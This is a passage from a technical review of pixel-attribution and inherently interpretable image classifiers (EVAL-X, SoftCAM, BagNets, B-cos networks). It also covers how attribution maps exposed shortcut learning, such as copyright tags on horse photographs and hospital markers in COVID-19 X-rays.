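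Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X to detect such codes. It is a predictor trained on randomly chosen pixels, so it never learns the selector's code and can use only the information in the pixels themselves. When EVAL-X made the predictions from L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to guessing. On X-rays for cardiomegaly, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections, and its accuracy on digits fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays and placed REAL-X first almost every time.

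Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Let S be the set of selected pixels and a their values. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(label | pixels in S equal a, and the explainer chose S) ≠ P(label | pixels in S equal a)

The choice of pixels carries information about the label beyond their values. One of the paper's examples has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time. If c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. This makes c a control-flow input, one that determines which other input matters. An explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. If we see only that a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. If we also know that the explainer chose a, then c must be 1 and the probability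 rises to 0.9.

Puli and colleagues prove that only explanations without encoding can reach the best possible EVAL-X score. But an explainer that may show only one input cannot reach that score, and the encoding explanation in this example scores higher than one that always shows c. Their test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the choice of inputs, so that every explanation without encoding ranks above every explanation with it.

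An E-map network can encode its prediction in the values it gives to pixels. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network trained to output the weights of a linear model for each image could hide its prediction in those weights. An E-map decoder has even more freedom, because its output isn't multiplied by the pixel values, so it can put the whole score on a black pixel. Encoding the prediction in pixel positions, as L2X can, would be useless to an E-map network, because its final layer gives every pixel a weight of one and the sum doesn't depend on where each value is.

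An E-map can also assign zero to a control-flow input. Suppose the score is ca + (1 − c)b, with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. The map (1, 0, 0), with the values in the order a, b, c, adds up to the score of 1. It assigns 0 to c, although changing c to 0 would lower the score to 0. With a black reference, the Shapley values are (0.5, 0, 0.5), because setting either a or c to 0 lowers the score to 0.

The most worrying form for medical images is prediction-based encoding, a term from Puli and colleagues. In their example, a film review contains the words "terrible", about the reviewer's day, and "not great", about the film. The explainer uses "not great" to predict that the review is negative, but then highlights "terrible", because that word goes with bad reviews more often than "not great" does. An E-map decoder could similarly assign to the heart a score that came from a hospital's marker in the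 corner of an X-ray. The map would still add up to the correct score and overlap closely with the radiologists' region. The small network's short reach makes this difficult, but the VGG16 version is less limited. There is no evidence that the published E-maps do this, but the tests of accuracy, stability and overlap could not rule it out.

A Shapley loss makes this kind of misplacement costly, because it repeatedly hides parts of the image and compares the map with the resulting scores. If the classifier needed only the marker, showing it the heart alone would not raise the score, and a map that credited the heart would have a high loss. (A surrogate could still credit the heart if the heart helped to predict the marker.)

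Shapley explainers can leak the true label in another way. FastSHAP produces a map for a class the user chooses, and if that is the true class, the map contains information that the image may not. *Don't be fooled* (2023) reports that the inputs such methods ranked highest could predict the true label better than the full set of inputs. Variants that explain the predicted probabilities of all classes together did not show this leak. An E-map decoder cannot be given the label because it receives only features of the image.

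## Classifiers built so that their evidence adds up

Two other designs restrict how a classifier computes the numbers it adds up, whereas the E-map network's decoder is largely unconstrained in how it distributes the score over the image. One design scores each region of the image separately, ideally without influence from other regions, and averages the scores. The other omits bias terms, so the network multiplies the whole image by a template and adds nothing else.

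### Scores that are already averages

Many image classifiers end with the same two steps. Their last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of positions, such as 16 × 16 for an image of 512 × 512 pixels, with a list of features at each position. Global average pooling averages each feature over the grid, and a linear layer multiplies the averages by weights and adds them up. If Aₖ(p) is feature k at position p, wₖ is its weight for the class and N is the number of positions, the score is

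f(x) = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σₚ Aₖ(p) + b = (1/N) Σₚ [Σₖ wₖAₖ(p) + b]

The two sums can be swapped, so the score is also the average of N local scores, Σₖ wₖAₖ(p), one for each position p. Class activation mapping (CAM), published by Zhou and colleagues in 2016, displays these local scores as a heatmap. The biases of earlier layers add no separate term to the sum, because the features already include their effects.

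In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) used this identity to recover evidence grids from five ordinary ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. Applying the final linear layer at every position gives each grid cell a score for every class. In about 94% of photographs, the correct class had the highest score in at least one cell on the object.

Averaging can hide strong evidence from one part of an image. If one of four cells has a local score of 8 and the others have −4, the image scores −1. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the network MaxViT chose the correct class for 23.3% of images, but the correct class came top in at least one cell for 56.9%. The second criterion is much easier to meet, since any cell will do. Karjauv also trained a ResNet-18 on artificial images with three to five symbols each, labelling each image with just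 one of its symbols, chosen at random. The network predicted the labelled symbol 26% of the time, the rate expected from picking one of the visible symbols at random. But 94% of the cells lying on symbols had a symbol from the image as their top class.

### What a position stands for

A cell's value can reflect evidence from outside the pixels beneath it, because the features at each position depend on every pixel in their receptive field, which can be much larger than the cell. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) gives a receptive field of 427 × 427 pixels for a ResNet-50, which is larger than an entire 224 × 224 photograph. In transformers, attention can also carry information between distant positions.

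Karjauv measured the effect by covering the object. The last two columns show how often the object's class scored highest in at least one background cell.

| Network | Accuracy | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4% | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 83.1% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 84.7% | 90.3% | 37.9% |

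In Swin and MaxViT, which use attention, the background appeared to contain evidence for the object in about 90% of photographs. In more than half of all photographs, that evidence disappeared when the object was removed, so it had probably come from the object's pixels. The average over cells is exact in every case, but a cell's value is the contribution of a position in the last layer, and the pixels that produced it may be elsewhere in the photograph.

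The remaining third may reflect real context, such as a web around a spider, but the cover can also change the result. Karjauv used an image generator to remove a garden spider from one photograph, and the top class for the cells on the web was still "spider web". Covering the now empty spot changed the top class for some of these cells to "garden spider".

### Training the evidence grid

*SoftCAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) makes the evidence grid an explicit layer of the classifier. It removes the pooling step and the final layers, computes a local score for each class at every position, and averages these scores to get the prediction. ResNet-50 has a single linear layer after pooling, so this only swaps the order of two sums, and the new network can compute the same functions as the old one. VGG-16 ends in several layers with ReLUs, so the modification changes which functions the network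 can compute.

An explicit grid also lets the designer train it directly. One version of SoftCAM adds the absolute values of all local scores to the training loss, which pushes unnecessary evidence towards zero. Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, an earlier version of the same paper, reports these accuracies on three medical tasks:

| Network | Diabetic eye disease | Drusen | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
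| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| VGG-16, SoftCAM | 91.5% | 99.4% | 95.7% |
| VGG-16, SoftCAM with penalty | 91.1% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50, SoftCAM | 89.9% | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-50, SoftCAM with penalty | 89.5% | 99.6% | 94.1% |

Berens measured localisation on photographs of diabetic eyes by taking the 15 highest-ranked patches of each map and counting how many contained a lesion that clinicians had marked. For ResNet-50, the proportion was 0.37 for Grad-CAM, 0.40 for SoftCAM and 0.52 for SoftCAM with the penalty, so most of the gain came from the penalty. For VGG-16, SoftCAM with the penalty tied with Grad-CAM at 0.65. The gains on cross-sectional retinal scans look much larger, but the paper lists identical localisation values for all five competing methods on both networks, which suggests a copying error.

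The maps that best matched the clinicians' marks were not always the best at finding what the network used. When Berens removed the top 15 patches from the diabetic-eye photographs one after another, ResNet-50's confidence averaged 0.69 with guided backpropagation and 0.78 with penalised SoftCAM (lower is better). SoftCAM also keeps the original network's coarse 16 × 16 grid and wide field of view, so the problem with background cells remains.

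### Small fields of view

A cell can represent the pixels beneath it only if it depends on no other pixels. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 so that each position depends only on a small square of pixels. Their BagNets combine the evidence from all these squares regardless of position. With squares of 33 × 33 pixels, the network ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With squares of 17 × 17 pixels, it still matched AlexNet, which popularised deep learning for images in 2012.

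*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter version of this approach to chest X-rays. It cuts each 512 × 512 pixel image into 64 separate patches, runs the same network on each, and averages the patch scores to get the image's score. Each patch therefore affects the image's score only through its own score.

The table compares networks with restricted and unrestricted fields of view. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than one without it. The unrestricted ImageNet result is for the ResNet-50 that Karjauv tested, so some of the gap between restricted and unrestricted networks on ImageNet may come from newer training methods.

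| Task | Field of view | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, correct class in top five | 33 × 33 | 87.6% | 95.1% |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease, accuracy | 33 × 33 | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| Severity of macular degeneration, accuracy | 33 × 33 | 74.5% | 78.2% |
| 14 chest X-ray labels, AUROC | 64 × 64 | 0.902 | 0.911 |

How much performance these classifiers lose depends on the task. BagNet lost none in detecting early signs of diabetic eye disease, which can be tiny. It lost almost four percentage points on macular degeneration, which may be because that disease often causes larger lesions. On chest X-rays, MedicalPatchNet nearly matched the unrestricted network for most findings but did noticeably worse on pneumonia, where larger patches helped. Averaging can combine separate signs of disease from distant patches, but it cannot compare patches, for instance to check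 whether the two lungs look alike.

Wienholt and colleagues compared the maps with regions that radiologists had outlined. The highest point of MedicalPatchNet's map fell inside the correct region in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the unrestricted network and 81.4% for a radiologist. On a measure of overlap that also counts missed and falsely detected findings, MedicalPatchNet's unscaled maps scored 0.056 and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.054. For correctly detected findings alone, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.238 and MedicalPatchNet scored 0.164.

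The patches make the maps blocky. Wienholt and colleagues smooth them by shifting the image and averaging the maps from each shift, which takes 4,096 passes if the image moves one pixel at a time. The smoothed map adds up to the average score of the shifted copies, which can differ from the original image's score. Even the exact version does not show which pixels within a patch mattered. A change that affects the whole image, such as a scanner's contrast setting, would raise or lower all the patch scores together, so the map could not isolate its effect.

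Djoumessi and colleagues try to recover the lost context by placing an attention layer between a BagNet and the evidence grid. On macular degeneration, this raised accuracy from 74.5% to 76.8%, and a version with a penalty on the evidence reached 77.3%. The penalised version also located diabetic lesions more precisely than a plain BagNet. But attention mixes positions within 10 × 10 windows, and within windows twice as wide in a second, coarser copy of the grid. A cell's value therefore no longer depends only on its own 33 × 33 pixels and may again include evidence from elsewhere.

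### The B-cos unit

B-cos networks keep the wide field of view and change the unit instead. An ordinary unit without a bias term multiplies its weights w by its input x, and the result equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(x, w). Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input as a vector, and the cosine measures how closely weights and input point in the same direction. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, in *B-cos Networks*, scale the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiply by extra powers of the cosine:

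B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · ŵ·x

The unit is linear when B = 1. The usual choice, B = 2, greatly reduces the output of weights that are poorly aligned with the input. For example, weights whose cosines with the input are 0.9 and 0.3 give outputs of 0.9‖x‖ and 0.3‖x‖ at B = 1, but 0.81‖x‖ and 0.09‖x‖ at B = 2.

The output of a B-cos unit never exceeds ‖x‖ and reaches that limit only if the weights are a scaled copy of the input, so larger weights cannot make up for poor alignment as they can in an ordinary unit. Training rewards high scores for the correct class, and a high score requires large outputs in every layer. The weights therefore have to align with patterns that occur in images of that class.

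This changes what a template looks like. The best template for a linear classifier depends on what the class has to be distinguished from, and it may include suppressors. Böhle and colleagues compare two problems that share one group of points but differ in the other. The best linear weights differed greatly between the problems, but at high B the best weights pointed towards the shared group in both. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%, but the maps located objects better.

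For a given image, each cosine is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights with rescaled rows. Multiplying these tables together gives

f(x) = W̃_L · … · W̃₂ · W̃₁ · x = W(x)x

This is the same collapse as in a ReLU network, except that factors between 0 and 1 replace the on-off switches and there is no constant b(x). The cosine factors already make the layers non-linear, so ReLU is unnecessary.

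We can turn the two-pixel network into a B-cos network by scaling its weights to length 1, removing the bias term and the ReLUs, and setting B = 2. This gives a new classifier with new scores. For the image (2, 1), its units compute:

| Unit | Weights ŵ | Product with input | Cosine | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 | 0.95 | 2.01 |
| Second hidden unit | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
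| Score | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.90 | 0.94 | 1.78 |

The template is (0.66, 0.47) and the map is (1.31, 0.47), which adds up to the score of 1.78.

### Letting dark pixels contribute

With the usual encoding, black pixels would get no share of the score, as in gradient times input. Böhle and colleagues therefore give each pixel six numbers instead of three: r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b, where r, g and b lie between 0 and 1. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute as much as white. The encoding also gives every colour its own direction, so the template can be displayed in colour.

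The extra channels bring back something like a bias term. If a unit gives r and 1 − r the same weight w, the two products add up to w for any r. The network can therefore give a pixel a share that does not depend on its colour. Completeness still holds because this constant is now counted in the pixel's share.

### Accuracy and localisation

Böhle and colleagues converted four standard designs and trained them on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.6% for VGG-11, but fell from 73.3% to 71.7% for ResNet-34, from 74.4% to 73.3% for DenseNet-121 and from 77.3% to 75.4% for Inception v3. With longer training, the converted DenseNet-121 matched the original's accuracy. The new units made training and use up to 60% slower.

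The localisation test used a 3 × 3 grid of photographs, each from a different class, and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the correct photograph. The B-cos maps came close to a perfect score, and none of the standard attribution methods did better on either the B-cos networks or the original ones. The score depends on both the map and the network, since a classifier that mixed evidence from several photographs would score poorly even with a perfect map.

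Several ideas in B-cos networks predate them. Liu and colleagues tested an equivalent of the B = 2 unit in 2018 as a way to improve accuracy. CoDA Nets, an earlier design by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, also collapse into one image-dependent template and encourage alignment, but they need their own architecture. Others removed the bias terms from ordinary networks, which makes gradient times input complete but often leaves the template hard to read. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the B-cos method to normalisation layers and attention, and its best models exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

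### Converting trained networks

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, start from finished networks instead of training new ones. An ordinary network is already a B-cos network with B = 1, unnormalised weights and bias terms. They first give it six-channel inputs in a way that leaves its output unchanged, then set B to 2 and all bias terms to zero, and train it further to repair the damage. For a ResNet-18, they also tested a version that kept its bias terms:

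| ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | 68.5% | 87.4% |
| Converted, with bias terms | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| Converted, without bias terms | 71.5% | 87.6% |

Removing the bias terms did not reduce accuracy, and it nearly doubled the localisation score.

Across twelve networks, converted models were on average 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos models trained from scratch, and they reached the same accuracy about five times as fast. Five of the twelve were also more accurate than the ordinary networks they came from, though they had received further training.

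| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, improved weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ViT-L | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

The strongest starting point, the ResNet-50 with improved weights, lost the most, at 3.6 points.

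Converted networks also keep the usual step of subtracting the average colour from every pixel. In the six-channel version, a pixel of exactly the average colour, which is a shade of grey or brown, becomes six zeros. The problem that the encoding solved for black pixels therefore returns for pixels of this colour.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. Maps for the overall match with a phrase such as "a photo of a cow" were spread over the whole image. Maps that gave more weight to the best-matching positions were much sharper, but they divide up a different score from the one CLIP normally computes.

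### Whether the explanation is faithful by construction

Arya and colleagues call B-cos explanations faithful by design because W(x) reproduces the output exactly. However, the cosines in W(x) also depend on the image, and the map does not show how the pixels determined them.

A single B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) shows how a pixel's share can differ from its effect on the output. For the image (2, 1), the cosine is 0.89, the output is 2 × 0.89 = 1.79 and the map is (1.79, 0). If we set the second pixel to zero, the cosine rises to 1 and the output to 2. The first pixel's share also rises to 2, although its value hasn't changed. The second pixel had therefore lowered the output by 0.21, but its share was zero.

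Gradient times input gives (2.15, −0.36) for the same unit and image. This map also adds up to 1.79, because doubling the image doubles the output, but in this map the second pixel is evidence against the class. More than one map can therefore satisfy completeness, even for a B-cos network. The template and the gradient are the same in a ReLU network, but they differ here because any small change to the image also changes the cosines.

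Writing a score as W(x)x is not much of a restriction either. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, call a function dynamically linear if it equals W(x)x for some weights that depend only on the input and the model's parameters. Any score that is zero for a black image meets this definition, since we can choose

Wᵢ(x) = f(x) · xᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼ²

for every other image. In the original two-pixel network, with its ReLUs and bias term, this gives the image (2, 1) a template of (2, 1) and a map of (4, 1), which adds up to 5. That template is only a copy of the image, scaled to give the right total. The case for B-cos maps therefore has to rest on W(x) being the weights that the layers actually applied, and on training having aligned those weights with the input. Groß and colleagues make the second point themselves when they contrast B-cos networks with ReLU networks.

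In *SIC*, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) call an explanation faithful if it satisfies six conditions, namely completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance, symmetry, linearity and the dummy condition, and offer a proof that B-cos maps meet all six. These conditions do not rule out the single-unit example. With a black reference image, sensitivity applies only to images with one lit pixel, and the dummy condition requires zero attribution for pixels without influence but also allows it for others.

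The same limit applies to B-cos vision transformers, where Böhle and colleagues count the attention weights as part of W(x), as in relevance propagation with frozen attention.

Wolf and colleagues consider it another drawback that W(x) differs for every image, because no single template then describes the whole classifier. Their network, SIC, compares an image with a fixed set of training images from each class and adds up the similarities. A user can inspect these training images in advance, and B-cos maps show which pixels produced each similarity.

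A pixel map shows where the evidence lies but not what the network found there. To address this, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, added a layer of learned concepts, such as "wheel" or "yellow", to a B-cos network. The score is then a sum over concepts, and each concept's activation is a sum over pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the score. Both sums are exact, but their weights depend on the image.

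Groß and colleagues applied B-cos units to graphs, including ones made by dividing images of handwritten digits into small connected regions. Some of the resulting maps showed contributions from the empty corners of the image, because the network receives each region's coordinates as well as its brightness, and the coordinates had affected the score.

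## What pixel maps have revealed about classifiers

Researchers have used pixel maps to find classifiers that reach the right answer from the wrong evidence, such as a copyright notice in the corner of a photograph. They notice relevance in an unexpected place on the map, guess what the classifier responds to there, and test the guess with an intervention, usually an edit to the image. The test is necessary because a map's values can add up to the classifier's score even when the map assigns relevance to the wrong pixels.

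### Blue sky and blank paper

Bach and colleagues reported two early examples in 2015 but tested only one. The untested example came from a bag-of-words classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes. In its maps for "aeroplane", blue sky tended to have positive values, while the tail of the plane consistently had negative ones. Bach and colleagues inferred that the sky counted towards the class, as people at the PASCAL VOC workshops had already suspected. They compared photographs with more and less blue in the sky, but did not alter the sky in any photograph to see whether the classifier's score changed.

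The other example came from a network that read handwritten digits. For a "4", its maps had strong positive values in the blank gap at the top. The same gap was negative in maps for "9", which suggests that the network used it to tell the two digits apart, since a stroke across the gap would turn a "4" into a "9". (Blank pixels could receive relevance because they had the value −1 and ink had the value 1.)

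Bach and colleagues tested whether blank pixels mattered by turning them into ink, starting with those that had the highest positive values. Across 983 fours and 1,011 threes, the prediction for the correct digit fell quickly, and the threes turned into eights. The prediction fell slowly when they instead flipped pixels with values near zero. This confirms that the network used blank pixels as evidence, although the experiment did not separately test the gap at the top of the "4".

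### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two classifiers on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC. One used Fisher vectors, a refinement of the bag-of-words approach, and the other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. On horses they did almost equally well, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher classifier and 81.60% for the network. (Average precision is high if a classifier ranks images of the class above all others.)

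The network's map placed relevance on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher classifier's map placed it mostly in the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs, in both the training and the test images. The tagged photographs came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

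The obvious guess was that the classifier took the tag as a sign of a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it in both directions:

- **Removing the tag.** When they edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher classifier's score dropped below the threshold and it no longer recognised the horse. The network's score hardly changed.
- **Adding the tag.** The Fisher classifier correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. With the tag pasted in, it did find one.

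They report these edits for individual images. Over the whole test set, the Fisher classifier found a larger proportion of tagged horses than untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network. That comparison alone would be weaker evidence, because photographs from one website may have more in common than the tag.

The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) recounts that the horse was found in 1907 to be reading its questioner's body language. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only the Fisher classifier relied on the tag. It computes separate features for eight areas of the image, which makes it easy to learn what a particular area should contain. It also learned only from the small PASCAL VOC training set, whereas the network had already learned about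 animals from ImageNet.

The Fisher classifier also recognised boats by the water around them. Boats below the horizon received negative relevance because they hid some of the water. In a rough test on a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher classifier found strong evidence against "boat" and chose "aeroplane", while the network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck.

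### Sorting the maps of a whole dataset

Someone had to look at individual maps to find the tag, which is impractical for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person needs to inspect only a few groups. It works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every image of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
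2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 values.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the links, assign the maps to groups and show these to a person.

The fourth step uses the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where W is a matrix of the link strengths between maps and D is a diagonal matrix of each map's total link strength. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them. In real data, groups are usually weakly linked, so the program looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

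Suppose four maps form two similar pairs. A link of strength 1 joins the maps within each pair, and a link of strength 0.1 joins one map in the first pair to one in the second. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. The jump from 0.095 to 2, after the second eigenvalue, indicates two groups.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher classifier's horse maps. In one group the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two it was on the copyright tag, with one group for upright photographs and the other for wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the tagged ones, because the tag covers so few pixels.

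SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that people had missed when inspecting its maps by hand. One group of "aeroplane" maps had strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network accepts only square images, so a program had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. This produces plain blue strips around an aeroplane in flight. Lapuschkin and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to treat plain strips as a sign of an aeroplane.

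They tested this by padding the same photographs in other ways. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most and removed the relevance at the edges, but left the map of the photograph itself almost unchanged. Plain sky-blue strips lowered the score much less than strips of a random colour. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain strips raised the "aeroplane" score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides, as expected from the maps. These results also give some support to the old suspicion about blue sky, though for a different classifier.

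Maps can also provide evidence that a classifier is not using a suspected shortcut, such as the hurdles in horse photographs. Both classifiers found horses more reliably when hurdles were present, but the network's maps had relevance on the horses and the riders' knees, not on the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network was responding to horses photographed from the front in mid-jump. They did not erase the hurdles to check, so this conclusion has less support than the one about the tag.

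### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they relied on. Like the earlier groups, they took their positive and negative images from different places:

| | Images without COVID-19 | Images with COVID-19 |
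|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from publications and websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

In such a dataset, a network can use any difference between the sources to identify the disease. Networks trained on Dataset I did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I. Using simpler models did not eliminate the gap, and neither did labeling Dataset II images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

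DeGrave and colleagues investigated the problem found in the external test using expected gradients, with COVID-negative training images as references. Some relevance fell on the lungs, but much fell on the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. The patients' shoulders were also higher in the positive images, often at the top edge. DeGrave and colleagues inferred that the networks were using these differences to recognise the source.

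They then edited example images and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19. As a control, they made 1,000 random changes of the same size to each image.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds | Random changes with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the marker from a negative one | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the marker from a positive one | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
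| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

In a separate check that did not use maps, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

They warn that even an external test can miss a shortcut if the same shortcut works in the new hospital. Patient position, for instance, differed in the same way in both datasets. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, though the edits do not measure that share directly. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models.

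### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many classifiers now use features from a large model pretrained without class labels. A shortcut in those features can affect every classifier built on them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts in several models. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

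A model without classes has no class score to explain, so they explained the similarity between two images, x and x′. The model turns each image into a list of features, and the similarity is the sum of the products of matching features. If Tᵏ(x) is the pixel map of feature k, the contribution of pixel i in one image together with pixel j in the other is

Σₖ Tᵢᵏ(x) · Tⱼᵏ(x′)

If the feature maps are complete, the contributions from all pairs of pixels add up to the similarity between the two images. The method, BiLRP, draws the strongest contributions as lines between the images.

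For PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions, the lines connected pieces of text in pairs of COVID-positive X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues inferred that a COVID-19 classifier built on the model's features would also rely on text. Such a classifier averaged 88.6% accuracy over the two classes. It made no mistakes on negative images from the US hospital, but it wrongly labeled as positive 40% of the negative images from the online collection that also supplied the positive ones. These results are consistent with the inference but don't prove it, because only 25 negative images came from the online collection, and they may share other features with the positive ones.

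The evidence is stronger for photographs. For two photographs of garbage trucks, the similarity computed by the original CLIP came partly from a text logo in the lower left corner. For pairs of fish photographs, all the models responded to the people in them, not the fish. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers built on each model, compared with a network trained on labels. For trucks, Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every photograph. For fish, they kept only the photographs with people and rebalanced the classes.

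| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo affected only CLIP, as expected from the maps. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised CLIP's accuracy on trucks with logos back to 85.0%. The fish result came from selecting photographs rather than editing them, so the selected photographs may also have been harder to classify for other reasons.

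Kauffmann and colleagues trace these shortcuts to the training methods. Words in an image help CLIP match it with the right text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is a reliable clue.

They also studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares a product photograph with photographs of faultless products. Its pixel maps mostly marked the defect, but a noticeable part of the relevance lay on the background for no obvious reason. They divided each pixel's relevance among coarse and fine patterns and found that the background relevance came mostly from very fine detail. They inferred that the detector would fail if this detail disappeared. When they shrank the photographs with a method that smooths fine detail, the proportion of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the image quality had improved.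 Blurring the photographs to remove the fine detail before they reached the detector largely solved the problem.

### Shortcuts planted by experimenters

These successes do not show how often maps miss a shortcut, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to find out in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, networks estimated a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one age group. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into that group, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

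The tests covered the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. When a faulty network received an image with the tag, all four methods marked the tag. The similarity between their maps and an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps of normal networks also marked the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, although those networks hardly used it. Relevance on a tag is therefore not enough to show that a classifier depends on it, which is why the edits to the horse photographs and X-rays were important.

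None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew to look for it. A map can mark the background without showing that the blur matters. Other tools may suit such cases better. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that are each trained to detect one property. If a network that detects only sharpness can separate the positive from the negative X-rays, the dataset contains a sharpness shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

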